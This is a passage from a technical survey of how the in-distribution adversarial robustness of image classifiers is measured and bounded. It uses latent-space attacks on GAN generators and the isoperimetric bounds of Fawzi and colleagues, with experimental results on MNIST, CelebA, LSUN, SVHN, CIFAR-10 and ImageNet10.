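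The random starts matter because Adam rarely moves a coordinate by much more than its learning rate in one step. With a learning rate of 0.005, a run of 40 steps can usually move a coordinate only about 0.2 across a box 0.6 wide. The search reports the share of images with an error anywhere in the box, rather than looking for the nearest error. The box reaches farther in higher dimensions. Its corners are 0.95 from the centre with ten latent numbers and would be 6.8 away with 511.

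### Limiting the likelihood of the perturbation

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, tie the limit to random noise. They wanted noise that leaves the overall distribution of codes unchanged, however strong it is. Adding plain Gaussian noise fails this test, because it makes codes longer on average. If $z$ and $\delta$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, each coordinate of $z + \sigma\delta$ has variance $1 + \sigma^2$. Dividing by the square root of this variance restores the original distribution:

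$$z' = \frac{z + \sigma\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level (the paper's $\varepsilon$). As $\sigma$ approaches zero, $z'$ approaches $z$, and as $\sigma$ grows without limit, $z'$ becomes a random code unrelated to $z$.

For a given $z$, the noisy code has mean $z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and variance $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ in each coordinate. The noise therefore does two things: it shrinks the code towards zero, by 10.6% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 29.3% at $\sigma = 1$, and then adds a Gaussian perturbation $\Delta$. The log-likelihood of a particular perturbation is

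$$c_1(\sigma) - c_2(\sigma)\,\|\Delta\|_2^2, \qquad c_2(\sigma) = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Requiring a minimum likelihood is therefore the same as limiting the length of $\Delta$. The search shrinks the code once, then looks for an error inside a ball around the shrunken code. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that shrinking softened an image's prominent features and moved it towards an average member of its class.

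Inside the ball, they run PGD on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. They rescale each gradient to a standard length so that the steps don't become too small or too large. To find the smallest perturbation, they run PGD repeatedly. The first run starts at the shrunken code with a very wide limit on the perturbation's length. For each later run, they choose a different starting point, reduce the limit to the length of the best perturbation so far, and shorten the steps in proportion.

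However, the perturbation preserves the distribution only if it is random. At $\sigma = 1$ in 511 dimensions, a typical code shrinks from a length of 22.6 to 16.0, and random noise, also about 16.0 long, brings it back to 22.6. The adversarial perturbations that Buzhinsky and colleagues found on faces had a length of only about 2, so the perturbed codes stayed much shorter than almost any random code. Such codes have a high probability density, but random sampling almost never produces them. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *StressDream* when steering video generators. The zero vector has the highest density of any Gaussian code, yet it lies far outside the "typical set" where nearly all samples fall.

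### Limiting the distance between images

Zhang and colleagues put the limit on the image itself:

$$\min_{z}\ L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f(g_y(z)), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|g_y(z) - x\|_2 \leq \epsilon,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. Projection is easy for a box or a ball because a short formula gives the nearest allowed point. Here the allowed codes are all those whose images lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and this set can have any shape. Even on the circle it consists of many separate intervals, since $z = 0$, $z = 1$ and $z = 2$ all produce the same point. For a neural network, finding the nearest allowed code would be another hard optimisation problem, to be solved again at every step.

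Zhang and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

$$\|g_y(z) - x\|_2 + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f(g_y(z)), y).$$

This Lagrangian form ignores $\epsilon$ during the search. Afterwards, they count only the adversarial images that turn out to lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

The result depends on $\lambda$. In the circle example, suppose the search starts near $x = (1, 0)$ and the loss is the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 0.809, or zero once the label has changed. With $\lambda = 1$, the distance term outweighs the loss at every code between 0 and 0.1, so the search returns to $x$ and fails. With $\lambda = 10$, the search reaches the boundary if it starts at a code beyond 0.016, but returns to $x$ if it starts closer. Zhang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ in five rounds of binary search, starting at 1, lowering it after a success and raising it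 after a failure. Each round allows up to 10,000 Adam steps, so an image can take 50,000 steps, compared with at most 200 in the search of Stutz and colleagues.

For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found a starting code by minimising the image distance alone, beginning from random noise. For ten ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN, this step failed to get within a small $\epsilon$ of the target image, so they started from the recorded code that had generated it. This guarantees at least one allowed point, but real photographs have no recorded code. On digits, the recorded code gave worse results than the optimised start, even though its image distance is zero.

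The choice of limit determines what the search measures. Only the image-distance limit matches the definitions of in-distribution robustness $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ and in-distribution adversarial risk, but it lets the code move into improbable regions. The other two limits keep the code nearby and let the image change by any amount, so their results are closer to latent robustness $r_Z$. The search of Buzhinsky and colleagues doesn't measure $r_Z$ exactly, because it measures distance from the shrunken code. In 2018, Song and colleagues started from a random code, so they had no original image to stay close to.

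### Latent robustness of fifteen classifiers

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested their method on MNIST digits, CelebA faces labelled male or female, and LSUN photographs of bedrooms and church exteriors. Each class had its own generator, with 64 latent dimensions for digits and 511 for faces and scenes. They trained five small classifiers for each dataset. The first was undertrained, with only one pass through the data, and the second had ordinary training. The third trained on images augmented with conventional changes such as small rotations and colour shifts. The fourth trained on images with visible Gaussian noise, which also improves robustness to ordinary attacks, and the fifth combined noise with augmentation.

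The table gives their 2020 results on reconstructed test images at $\sigma = 0.5$. Pixel distance is the average size of the smallest ordinary adversarial perturbation found, and latent distance is the same for latent perturbations. Each is divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, so a typical latent code has length 1. The last column gives the share of images for which PGD found no error within a latent distance of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets.

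| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undertrained | 98.2% | 0.0919 | 0.306 | 33.8% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0892 | 0.330 | 41.7% |
| MNIST | Augmentation | 98.7% | 0.1124 | 0.337 | 43.2% |
| MNIST | Noise | 99.1% | 0.1702 | 0.332 | 40.8% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.3% | 0.1687 | 0.339 | 41.3% |
| CelebA | Undertrained | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 | 22.7% |
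| CelebA | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 | 32.8% |
| CelebA | Augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 | 30.5% |
| CelebA | Noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 | 31.5% |
| CelebA | Both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 | 24.3% |
| LSUN | Undertrained | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.079 | 36.3% |
| LSUN | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 | 47.3% |
| LSUN | Augmentation | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.104 | 43.5% |
| LSUN | Noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 | 36.7% |
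| LSUN | Both | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.102 | 40.2% |

On CelebA, the correlation between latent distance and clean accuracy is 0.97 across the five classifiers. The correlation between latent distance and pixel distance is only 0.02, although the noise-trained classifiers withstand pixel changes three to four times as large as the others do. Latent distance's correlations with accuracy and pixel distance are 0.63 and 0.25 on LSUN, and 0.39 and 0.55 on MNIST. With five classifiers per dataset, only the CelebA correlation with accuracy is strong enough to be meaningful.

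Buzhinsky and colleagues concluded in 2020, from all their measures together, that latent and conventional robustness were unrelated or negatively related on CelebA and LSUN, but correlated on MNIST. In the 2021 journal version, for which they trained three classifiers of each type, they call the relationship inconclusive. Average latent distance had a small positive correlation with conventional robustness, while the share of images with no error found had a negative one. On generated LSUN images, for example, the noise-trained classifiers had a slightly larger average distance than the ordinary ones (0.058 against 0.056), but PGD found no error within a distance of 0.1 for only 7.3% of their images, against 24.4% for the ordinary classifiers. The two measures summarise the same distances differently, so noise training can improve one and worsen the other. They also suspect that differences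 between the two PGD procedures contributed.

The journal version adds a small test with BigGAN and five pretrained ImageNet classifiers. In this test, latent and conventional robustness were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.57 depending on the measure. The one robust classifier withstood pixel changes about 14 times as large as the best ordinary classifier did, but its latent distance was only slightly larger, at 0.077 against 0.074.

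At similar latent distances, noise training made the adversarial images for the CelebA and LSUN classifiers differ more from the originals in both pixel distance and appearance. Latent distance alone does not capture this improvement, which concerns image distance and therefore $r_{\mathrm{in}}$.

Buzhinsky and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between latent robustness and accuracy, both of which they call speculative. One is that accuracy measures exposure to random natural errors, while latent robustness measures exposure to the worst ones nearby. The other extends a 2019 result by Gilmer and colleagues, who connected the distance to the nearest error with the error rate under Gaussian noise, a connection that is exact for a flat boundary. Because the latent noise preserves the distribution, the average error rate under this noise should equal the error rate on reconstructed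 images, which is close to the ordinary error rate.

The CelebA figures fit this explanation well. The ordinary classifier mislabelled 1.6% of the reconstructed faces. If these errors lay beyond one flat boundary in a 511-dimensional Gaussian space, the average scaled distance to that boundary would be 0.095, and the search measured 0.097. For the other four classifiers, the same calculation gives 0.071 to 0.087, and the search measured 0.080 to 0.096. On these images, latent distance may add little information beyond the error rate.

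The largest discrepancies, about 15%, are for the two noise-trained classifiers, where the measured distances exceed the calculated ones. For a given error rate, errors are furthest away on average when they lie beyond a flat boundary. The larger measurements therefore suggest that the search missed nearer errors, unless the encoded and shrunken codes depart too far from the Gaussian that the calculation assumes. On generated faces the fit is worse and the measured distance is smaller than the calculated one, at 0.069 against 0.093 for the ordinary classifier. Buzhinsky and colleagues think classifiers are less confident on generated images because these images are of lower quality.

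### Artifacts and overstated distances

The MNIST perturbations were very large, at about a third of a typical code's length. Buzhinsky and colleagues say that these perturbations made the codes much longer and moved them into parts of the latent space where the generators had not been trained. They attribute this to how easy digits are to classify. Part of the contrast with the other datasets comes from the scaling, though, because MNIST codes have only 64 numbers. Before division by the typical code length, the perturbations have lengths of 2.4 to 2.7 on MNIST and 1.8 to 2.2 on CelebA. The difference is greater relative to the code's length, so an MNIST perturbation can more easily push the code out of the usual range.

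On CelebA the perturbations were small, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ about half of the images had visible artifacts. Their codes were more likely under the Gaussian than the original codes, so a high likelihood did not guarantee a plausible face. The images looked better at $\sigma = 1$, which shrinks the code more. The face and scene generators had trained only on codes of one fixed length, so every shrunken code was unlike their training codes.

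An image with artifacts may not be in-distribution, and counting it as an error understates robustness. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that missed errors overstate robustness, possibly more for some classifiers than for others, so the ranking may be wrong. They used 12 restarts to limit this. For the smallest perturbations on CelebA and LSUN, they used a single slower run after checking that restarts made no significant difference. That check can't rule out errors that every run misses. They also point out that experiments had shown PGD to work well on pixels, but nobody had done similar experiments for latent spaces.

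### Local optima

It is hard to tell whether an attack has missed an error, because nobody knows where the nearest one is. Latent gradient descent is easier to test on recovering a known latent code. The experimenter generates a target image from a known code, starts the search from a different code and minimises the distance between the target and the image generated from the current code. The lowest possible distance is zero, so a search that ends above zero has failed to find the minimum.

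*Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) ran this test with codes of 100 numbers between −1 and 1. In the failed runs, some numbers got stuck at −1 or 1. Replacing them with new random values helped, but this can't free a search from a local minimum inside the range. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that components of Gaussian codes also got stuck after unlucky starts, and extended the resampling to them. An attack can't resample as freely, because the nearest error may lie at the edge of the allowed region.

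Larger generators made the problem worse. *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (2020) reports that gradient-based searches often ended in poor local minima, and that combining gradient steps with CMA, an evolutionary method, gave better results. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, describes similar findings for StyleGAN2 and notes that a stable reconstruction may take a prohibitive number of random starts. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of GAN latent codes to attack classifiers, without using gradients.

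Existing convergence proofs require favourable conditions. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) proves fast convergence when the loss landscape meets a condition called a local error bound. It checks the condition on networks with random weights and on small constructed examples, such as one with two latent numbers and 100 outputs. Many earlier proofs also assume random weights and far more outputs than latent numbers. A large trained generator may not satisfy any of these assumptions.

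DeepFool works well on pixels, but it often diverged when Buzhinsky and colleagues tried it in latent space. The attack treats the classifier as locally linear and jumps to where the decision boundary should be. Limiting the size of the gradients restored convergence, but DeepFool then needed many more steps, so the researchers kept using PGD.

They don't explain the divergence, but weak latent gradients could cause it. DeepFool's step is the remaining score gap divided by the slope, so a small slope produces a large step. At $z = 0.01$ on the circle, the score is 0.189 above the boundary and its slope is 0.39, so DeepFool would move the code by 0.48. The new point would be almost opposite the starting point, at a distance of 2.00, although the nearest error is 0.56 away.

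Diffusion models are harder to search this way because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Seo and colleagues note that with 50 steps, this takes a lot of memory and the gradient can vanish. They avoid this backward pass by multiplying the gradient at the finished video by a constant and using it in place of the gradient at the starting noise. In effect, this drops $J^{\top}$ from the chain rule, so the gradient can include changes to the video that the generator can't make.

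### Codes that drift away from the prior

More gradient steps can help a search find errors it would otherwise miss, but they can also move the code away from the Gaussian distribution on which the generator was trained (its prior). Most of the recent evidence for this drift comes from work that optimises codes to improve images or visualise features rather than to fool classifiers, but the gradient calculation is the same.

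When *CARINOX* (2025), a method for making images match their text prompts, ran without its penalty on the code's length, its images gradually developed noise, oversaturated colours and artifacts, even when they partly satisfied the prompt. In *InpaintSLat* (2026), which fills in missing parts of 3D objects, the generated part became more distorted with each round of optimisation, although the preserved part still looked right. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) identifies two causes of such failures. Each convolutional layer of a decoder adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and latent values outside roughly −3 to 3 decode to overexposed images.

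A distorted image that the classifier gets wrong would count as a successful attack. A success rate that rises with the number of steps could therefore mean either that the search is improving or that the latent codes are drifting.

A check on the code's length can catch some of this drift. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) classifies a code as out-of-distribution if its squared length exceeds the 99th percentile for Gaussian codes. In 511 dimensions, this flags codes more than about 7% longer than usual. The check never flags short codes, so it would pass the zero vector, and it ignores how the individual values are distributed. The same paper shows that repeatedly adding noise and clipping the result, as an existing test generator does, makes the values non-Gaussian.

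Penalties during the search can cover more properties. *InpaintSLat* penalises departures from the Gaussian's mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Seo and colleagues combine penalties on the code's length, correlations between its values and patterns in its frequency spectrum. These penalties matter particularly for diffusion models whose starting noise has as many numbers as their output. Such a model can in principle produce almost any output from some noise vector, so an output counts as in-distribution only if its noise is typical.

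Seo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses in a fifth of time steps, so that they knew which futures were possible. They report that the method pushed the generated futures towards failure only when failure was possible. On video models of driving and robot manipulation, it raised the share of high-impact outcomes detected from 54% to 94%.

Another approach is to build the constraint into the search space. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (2025) searches over weighted combinations of a few random codes and rescales each combination so that it keeps the Gaussian statistics. The noise formula of Buzhinsky and colleagues has the same structure, with two codes and weights of 1 and $\sigma$. A search restricted in this way can miss the nearest error, which may not be a combination of the chosen codes.

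Keeping the code close to the prior does not remove local optima. Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, optimised codes to control which way objects face in an image, and found that gradient ascent still got stuck when they used a penalty on length. They replaced it with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise at every step:

$$z_{i+1} = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; z_i + \gamma\eta\, \nabla R(z_i) + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\delta_i.$$

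Here $R$ is the reward to be increased, $\eta$ sets its strength and $\gamma$ is the step size. Without the reward, the update is exactly the distribution-preserving noise of Buzhinsky and colleagues, with $\gamma = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. They shrink the code once and then search without noise, whereas the Langevin method shrinks it and adds fresh noise at every step, which keeps the code's length near normal.

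Min and colleagues prove that the continuous version of this process settles into a distribution that balances high reward against closeness to the prior. If the reward were the classifier's loss, the method would sample misclassified images, favouring those the generator is likely to produce. These samples would better represent the errors users are likely to meet, but the method would not find the misclassified image nearest to a given one unless the reward also penalised distance from the given image.

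## Proofs of how large in-distribution perturbations can be, and measurements against them

Random and gradient searches test one classifier on one input at a time, and they may miss adversarial examples that exist. Fawzi and colleagues proved an upper limit on in-distribution robustness that holds for every possible classifier. The limit depends only on how smoothly the generator turns codes into images and on the share of the data in each class.

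### How sets of codes grow

The proof rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. Take any set $A$ of latent codes and add every code within a distance $t$ of it. Among all sets that start with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least from this enlargement. So if $A$ has Gaussian probability $\Phi(a)$, the enlarged set $A_t$ satisfies

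$$\Pr(A_t) \geq \Phi(a + t).$$

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. A set that contains half of all codes has $a = 0$, and enlarging it by a distance of 2 raises its probability to at least 97.7%. A set that contains 5% of codes grows to at least 26% when enlarged by 1, 64% when enlarged by 2 and 91% when enlarged by 3. These distances are short in 100 dimensions, where a typical code lies about 10 from the centre and two random codes lie about 14 apart.

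### A limit for every classifier

Let $B_i$ be the set of codes whose images the classifier labels $i$, and let $A$ be the set of all other codes, with probability $\Phi(a_i)$. Enlarging $A$ by $t$ adds the codes in $B_i$ that lie within $t$ of a code with a different label. These added codes have probability at least $\Phi(a_i + t) - \Phi(a_i)$. The added sets for different classes don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to a lower bound on the share of codes with latent robustness $r_Z$ of at most $t$.

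Moving from codes to images requires an assumption about the generator. Suppose it has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that two codes a distance $t$ apart never give images more than $Lt$ apart. Then a code within $\eta/L$ of another label has an image within $\eta$ of one, and for $K$ classes

$$\Pr(r_{\mathrm{in}} \leq \eta) \geq \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\Phi\left(a_i + \frac{\eta}{L}\right) - \Phi(a_i)\right].$$

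This is Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues, who state it for a looser notion of smoothness that also allows the generator to jump. When no class takes up more than half of the data, it simplifies to

$$\Pr(r_{\mathrm{in}} \leq \eta) \geq 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ the right-hand side is $1 - 1.253 \times 0.135 = 0.83$, so for any classifier, at least 83% of inputs have an in-distribution robustness of no more than $2L$. This simplified bound is looser than the full sum, which gives 95.4% for two equal classes and 99.5% for ten. The bound tightens as classes are added because each class is smaller and its codes lie closer to a border.

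Whether $2L$ is a small perturbation depends on the size of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale the data so that an image, treated as a vector, has the same average length as a code, about $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ latent numbers. If $L = 1$, then $2L$ is a fifth of an image's length when $d = 100$ and 2% of it when $d = 10{,}000$. If $L$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, this fraction does not shrink. The circle from the first section is an extreme case, because its generator has $L = 2\pi$ and the theorem only guarantees a different label within a distance of 12.6, while no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart.

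The bound becomes an equality if the classifier's boundary is flat in latent space and the generator stretches every distance by exactly $L$. For a given split of the data into two classes, a flat latent boundary is therefore the most robust possible. Fawzi and colleagues contrast it with a checkerboard, which divides latent space into unit cubes and labels them alternately. The share of codes within $\eta$ of the other label is at least $1 - (1-\eta)^d$. In 100 dimensions with $\eta = 0.02$, that is 87% of codes, against 1.6% for a flat boundary through the centre, even though both classifiers split the data in half. The checkerboard is more fragile because most codes have at least one of their 100 coordinates near the edge of a cube.

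Because $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ does not depend on the true class, the theorem also applies to the correct labelling. If $L$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$, most images therefore lie close to a true border between classes. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people really are insensitive to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. They see no contradiction at the usual 100 dimensions, where the limits remain large enough.

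### From generated images to all images

The limit also applies to unconstrained robustness $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$, which never exceeds $r_{\mathrm{in}}$. Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues shows that a much lower limit on $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ cannot hold for every classifier. They take a classifier $f$ and define a new one, $\tilde{f}$, which gives each input the label that $f$ gives the nearest generated image. The two classifiers agree on generated images, so they have the same accuracy and the same $r_{\mathrm{in}}$.

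To see what happens elsewhere, let $x$ be a generated image, $x'$ any altered version to which $\tilde{f}$ gives another label, and $g(z^*)$ the generated image nearest to $x'$. Since $x$ is also a generated image, $g(z^*)$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x - g(z^*)\| \leq \|x - x'\| + \|x' - g(z^*)\| \leq 2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The left-hand side is at least $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$, because $g(z^*)$ is a generated image with a different label. So the altered version must lie at least $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)/2$ away from $x$, which gives $r_{\mathrm{unc}} \geq r_{\mathrm{in}}/2$ for $\tilde{f}$.

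On the circle, the original classifier had $r_{\mathrm{in}} = 0.618$ at the point $(1, 0)$ but $r_{\mathrm{unc}} = 0.191$, because an attacker could move straight into the interior. The new classifier maps that interior point back to $(1, 0)$ and labels it A. Its boundary is the ray at 36 degrees, which is 0.588 from $(1, 0)$, farther than the 0.309 that Theorem 2 guaranteed. In practice, this repair takes a lot of computation because every prediction requires a search for the nearest generated image, and such searches can get stuck in local optima.

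The same argument extends to pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of generated images, and no class is too large, then at least $83\% - 2\delta$ of inputs have a perturbation of length $2L$ or less that changes both classifiers' labels. With 5% disagreement, that is 73% of inputs. The perturbed input is itself a generated image, so it is in-distribution too. This is one explanation for why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another.

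These limits assume that the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. Theorem 4 relaxes the assumption by letting the two distributions differ by a Wasserstein distance $\delta$, the average distance generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. The limit on average robustness then increases by $\delta$. With a Lipschitz generator and equal classes, it is $0.80L + \delta$ for two classes, $0.47L + \delta$ for ten and $0.28L + \delta$ for a thousand. The theorem limits $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ but not $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, because a real photograph may lie slightly outside the generator's range, and the nearby generated image with another label may not be one that the true distribution could produce.

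### House numbers and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limits with measured robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with a 100-dimensional latent space. They searched for perturbations with DeepFool.

The values below are 25th percentiles, so a quarter of generated images have robustness at or below the given value. Each value is a fraction of the average length of an image or, for $r_Z$, of a code.

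| Dataset | Classifier | Error rate | $r_Z$ | $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ | $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | *Upper limit for any classifier* | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | *Upper limit for any classifier* | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
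| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The latent limit needs no information about the generator and is easy to reproduce. With ten equal classes, the sum in Theorem 1 reaches 25% at $t = 0.158$, and dividing by the typical code length of 10 gives 0.016. ResNet-101 comes within a factor of 2.4 of this limit. In image space the same network falls short by a factor of 12, with an $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ of 0.031 against a limit of 0.36. Most of the extra shortfall comes from converting the latent limit to image space. The image-space limit allows for the generator's near-worst stretching around each code, but DeepFool found perturbations in directions that the generator stretches much less. Fawzi and colleagues also suspect that the smoothness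 assumption makes the image-space limit loose. On CIFAR-10 the classifiers fall further below the latent limit, by factors of 4 to 6, so the conversion explains less of their image-space shortfall.

The SVHN limit of 0.36 is more than a third of the length of the image, and a perturbation that large would usually be obvious. The limit therefore doesn't show that every classifier must have imperceptible in-distribution adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.10 comes closer, though Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation's length is a poor guide to whether people notice it.

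On SVHN the ratio of $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ to $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ falls from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers approach the factor of two in Theorem 2. Their CIFAR-10 figures don't support this. The ratio there is 21 for VGG and 30 for the larger and more accurate Wide ResNet, and adversarial training brings it down to 4. On SVHN, $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ doesn't follow accuracy either, since ResNet-101 makes fewer than half as many errors as LeNet but has a slightly smaller $r_{\mathrm{in}}$. DeepFool often diverged in latent space when Buzhinsky and colleagues tried it, so the small differences in $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ may not mean much.

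### One generator per class

Theorem 1 relies on codes of different classes lying next to each other in one latent space. A class-conditional generator has a separate latent space for each class, and a perfect classifier gives every code in a given space the same label, so no space contains the boundary between classes that the proof needs. Zhang and colleagues instead start from the classifier's errors.

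Let $R_i$ be the error rate on class $i$. The misclassified codes of that class form a set of probability $R_i$. Enlarge the set by $\epsilon/L_i$, where $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of that class's generator. Every code in the enlarged set gives an image within $\epsilon$ of a misclassified image of the same class. The isoperimetric inequality then gives, with $p_i$ the share of class $i$ in the data,

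$$\text{in-distribution adversarial risk} \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(R_i) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_i}\right) - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of codes around which the generator is steeper than $L_i$. The proof counts only images that the classifier gets wrong, so its conclusion is about true errors, unlike that of Theorem 1.

Suppose the classifier has a 5% error rate on every class and $\epsilon/L = 1$. Then at least $\Phi(-1.645 + 1) = 26\%$ of inputs have an error within $\epsilon$, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 74%, which Zhang and colleagues round to 75%. If the error rate were 5% overall but could vary by class, all the errors could be in one of ten equal classes, with half of that class misclassified. Fewer correctly classified images would then be near an error, and the limit would rise to 92%. Zhang and colleagues prove that concentrating errors in this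 way is the best case for robustness.

These ceilings bound intrinsic robustness, a term from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) for the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a given set can reach. The set has to exclude perfect classifiers, which would reach 100%, so Zhang and colleagues use all classifiers with an error rate of at least $\alpha$.

Measured in-distribution robustness gives a lower bound on the best achievable full robust accuracy, which the upper bound alone doesn't determine. For any classifier $f$ in the set, suppose another classifier makes the same errors as $f$ on generated images and is correct on everything else. An attacker gains nothing by searching beyond the generated images, because this classifier makes no mistakes there. Its full robust accuracy therefore equals the in-distribution robust accuracy of $f$, so the best classifier in the set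 must do at least as well. Nobody can build this hypothetical classifier, since it requires the correct answer for every possible input. The repaired classifier of Theorem 2 doesn't need this knowledge, but it keeps only half of the distance.

### Estimated ceilings and achieved robustness

No exact method can compute $L$ for a large generator, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each class, they drew 1,000 codes, then drew 2,000 more within a distance of 0.5 of each one. They recorded the largest ratio of image distance to code distance around each of the 1,000 codes and took the 99.9th percentile of these ratios as the estimate. The estimates for a generator of handwritten digits were 7.9 for the digit 0 and 10.3 for the digit 4. For BigGAN, with its images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, they were 10.4 for hartebeest and 14.5 for jeeps.

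An ordinary GAN that generates all ten digits from a single latent space came out much steeper, at 27.0, presumably because its output must also change from one digit to another. Zhang and colleagues report that with this value the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no information at distances below 3, but this is true only of the theorem's simplified forms. For ten equal classes, the full sum still implies that at least 18% of digits are within a distance of 3 of a generated image with another label.

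They then trained robust classifiers on generated images, so that the experiment used the same distribution as the theorem. On both datasets they used adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy against robustness. A third method, LP-Certify, trains a network so that its robustness can be proved, but it was practical only for digits. They measured the robust accuracies in the table by attacking the pixels with PGD. ImageNet10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN.

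| Generated data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LP-Certify | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Digits | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Digits | *Ceiling* | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
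| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10 | *Ceiling* | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

On ImageNet10 at $\epsilon = 2$, the ceiling is 81.8% and neither classifier reaches 50%. The ceiling assumes an error rate of 15%, chosen to match the best clean accuracy, so it would be 85% even with no attacker. The theorem lowers it by only about three points because $\epsilon/L$ is only about 0.13. The published ceilings fit the version of the theorem that assumes 15% errors in every class. If the errors could instead fill one whole class and half of another, the ceiling would be about 84.5%.

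The theorem explains very little of the vulnerability measured with PGD. Zhang and colleagues estimated in-distribution robustness every five epochs during training. In every setting it was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the ceiling, especially on ImageNet10. They conclude that current robust classifiers are far from the intrinsic limit, and that the earlier theoretical claim of inevitable adversarial examples does not apply to real image distributions.

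### Two biases that narrow the gap

The true intrinsic robustness should lie between the measured lower bound and the estimated upper bound. Errors make the lower bound too high and the upper bound too low, so the range looks narrower than it is.

Sampling underestimates $L$, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes the ceiling too low. The error can be large in many dimensions. For example, if a generator stretches one of its 100 latent directions by a factor of 10 and leaves the others unchanged, then $L = 10$. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the stretched one, so the image typically moves only 1.4 times as far as the code. The largest ratio among 2,000 random directions is typically about 3.6. Fawzi and colleagues instead ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent around each of 100 codes to find the most distant image. This should get closer to the true maximum, but the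 estimate would still be too low if the ascent reached only a local optimum.

However, underestimating $L$ has a limited effect on the ImageNet10 ceiling. If the true $L$ were three times the estimate, the ceiling at $\epsilon = 2$ would rise from 81.8% to about 84%, and no value of $L$ could raise it much above 85%, the assumed clean accuracy.

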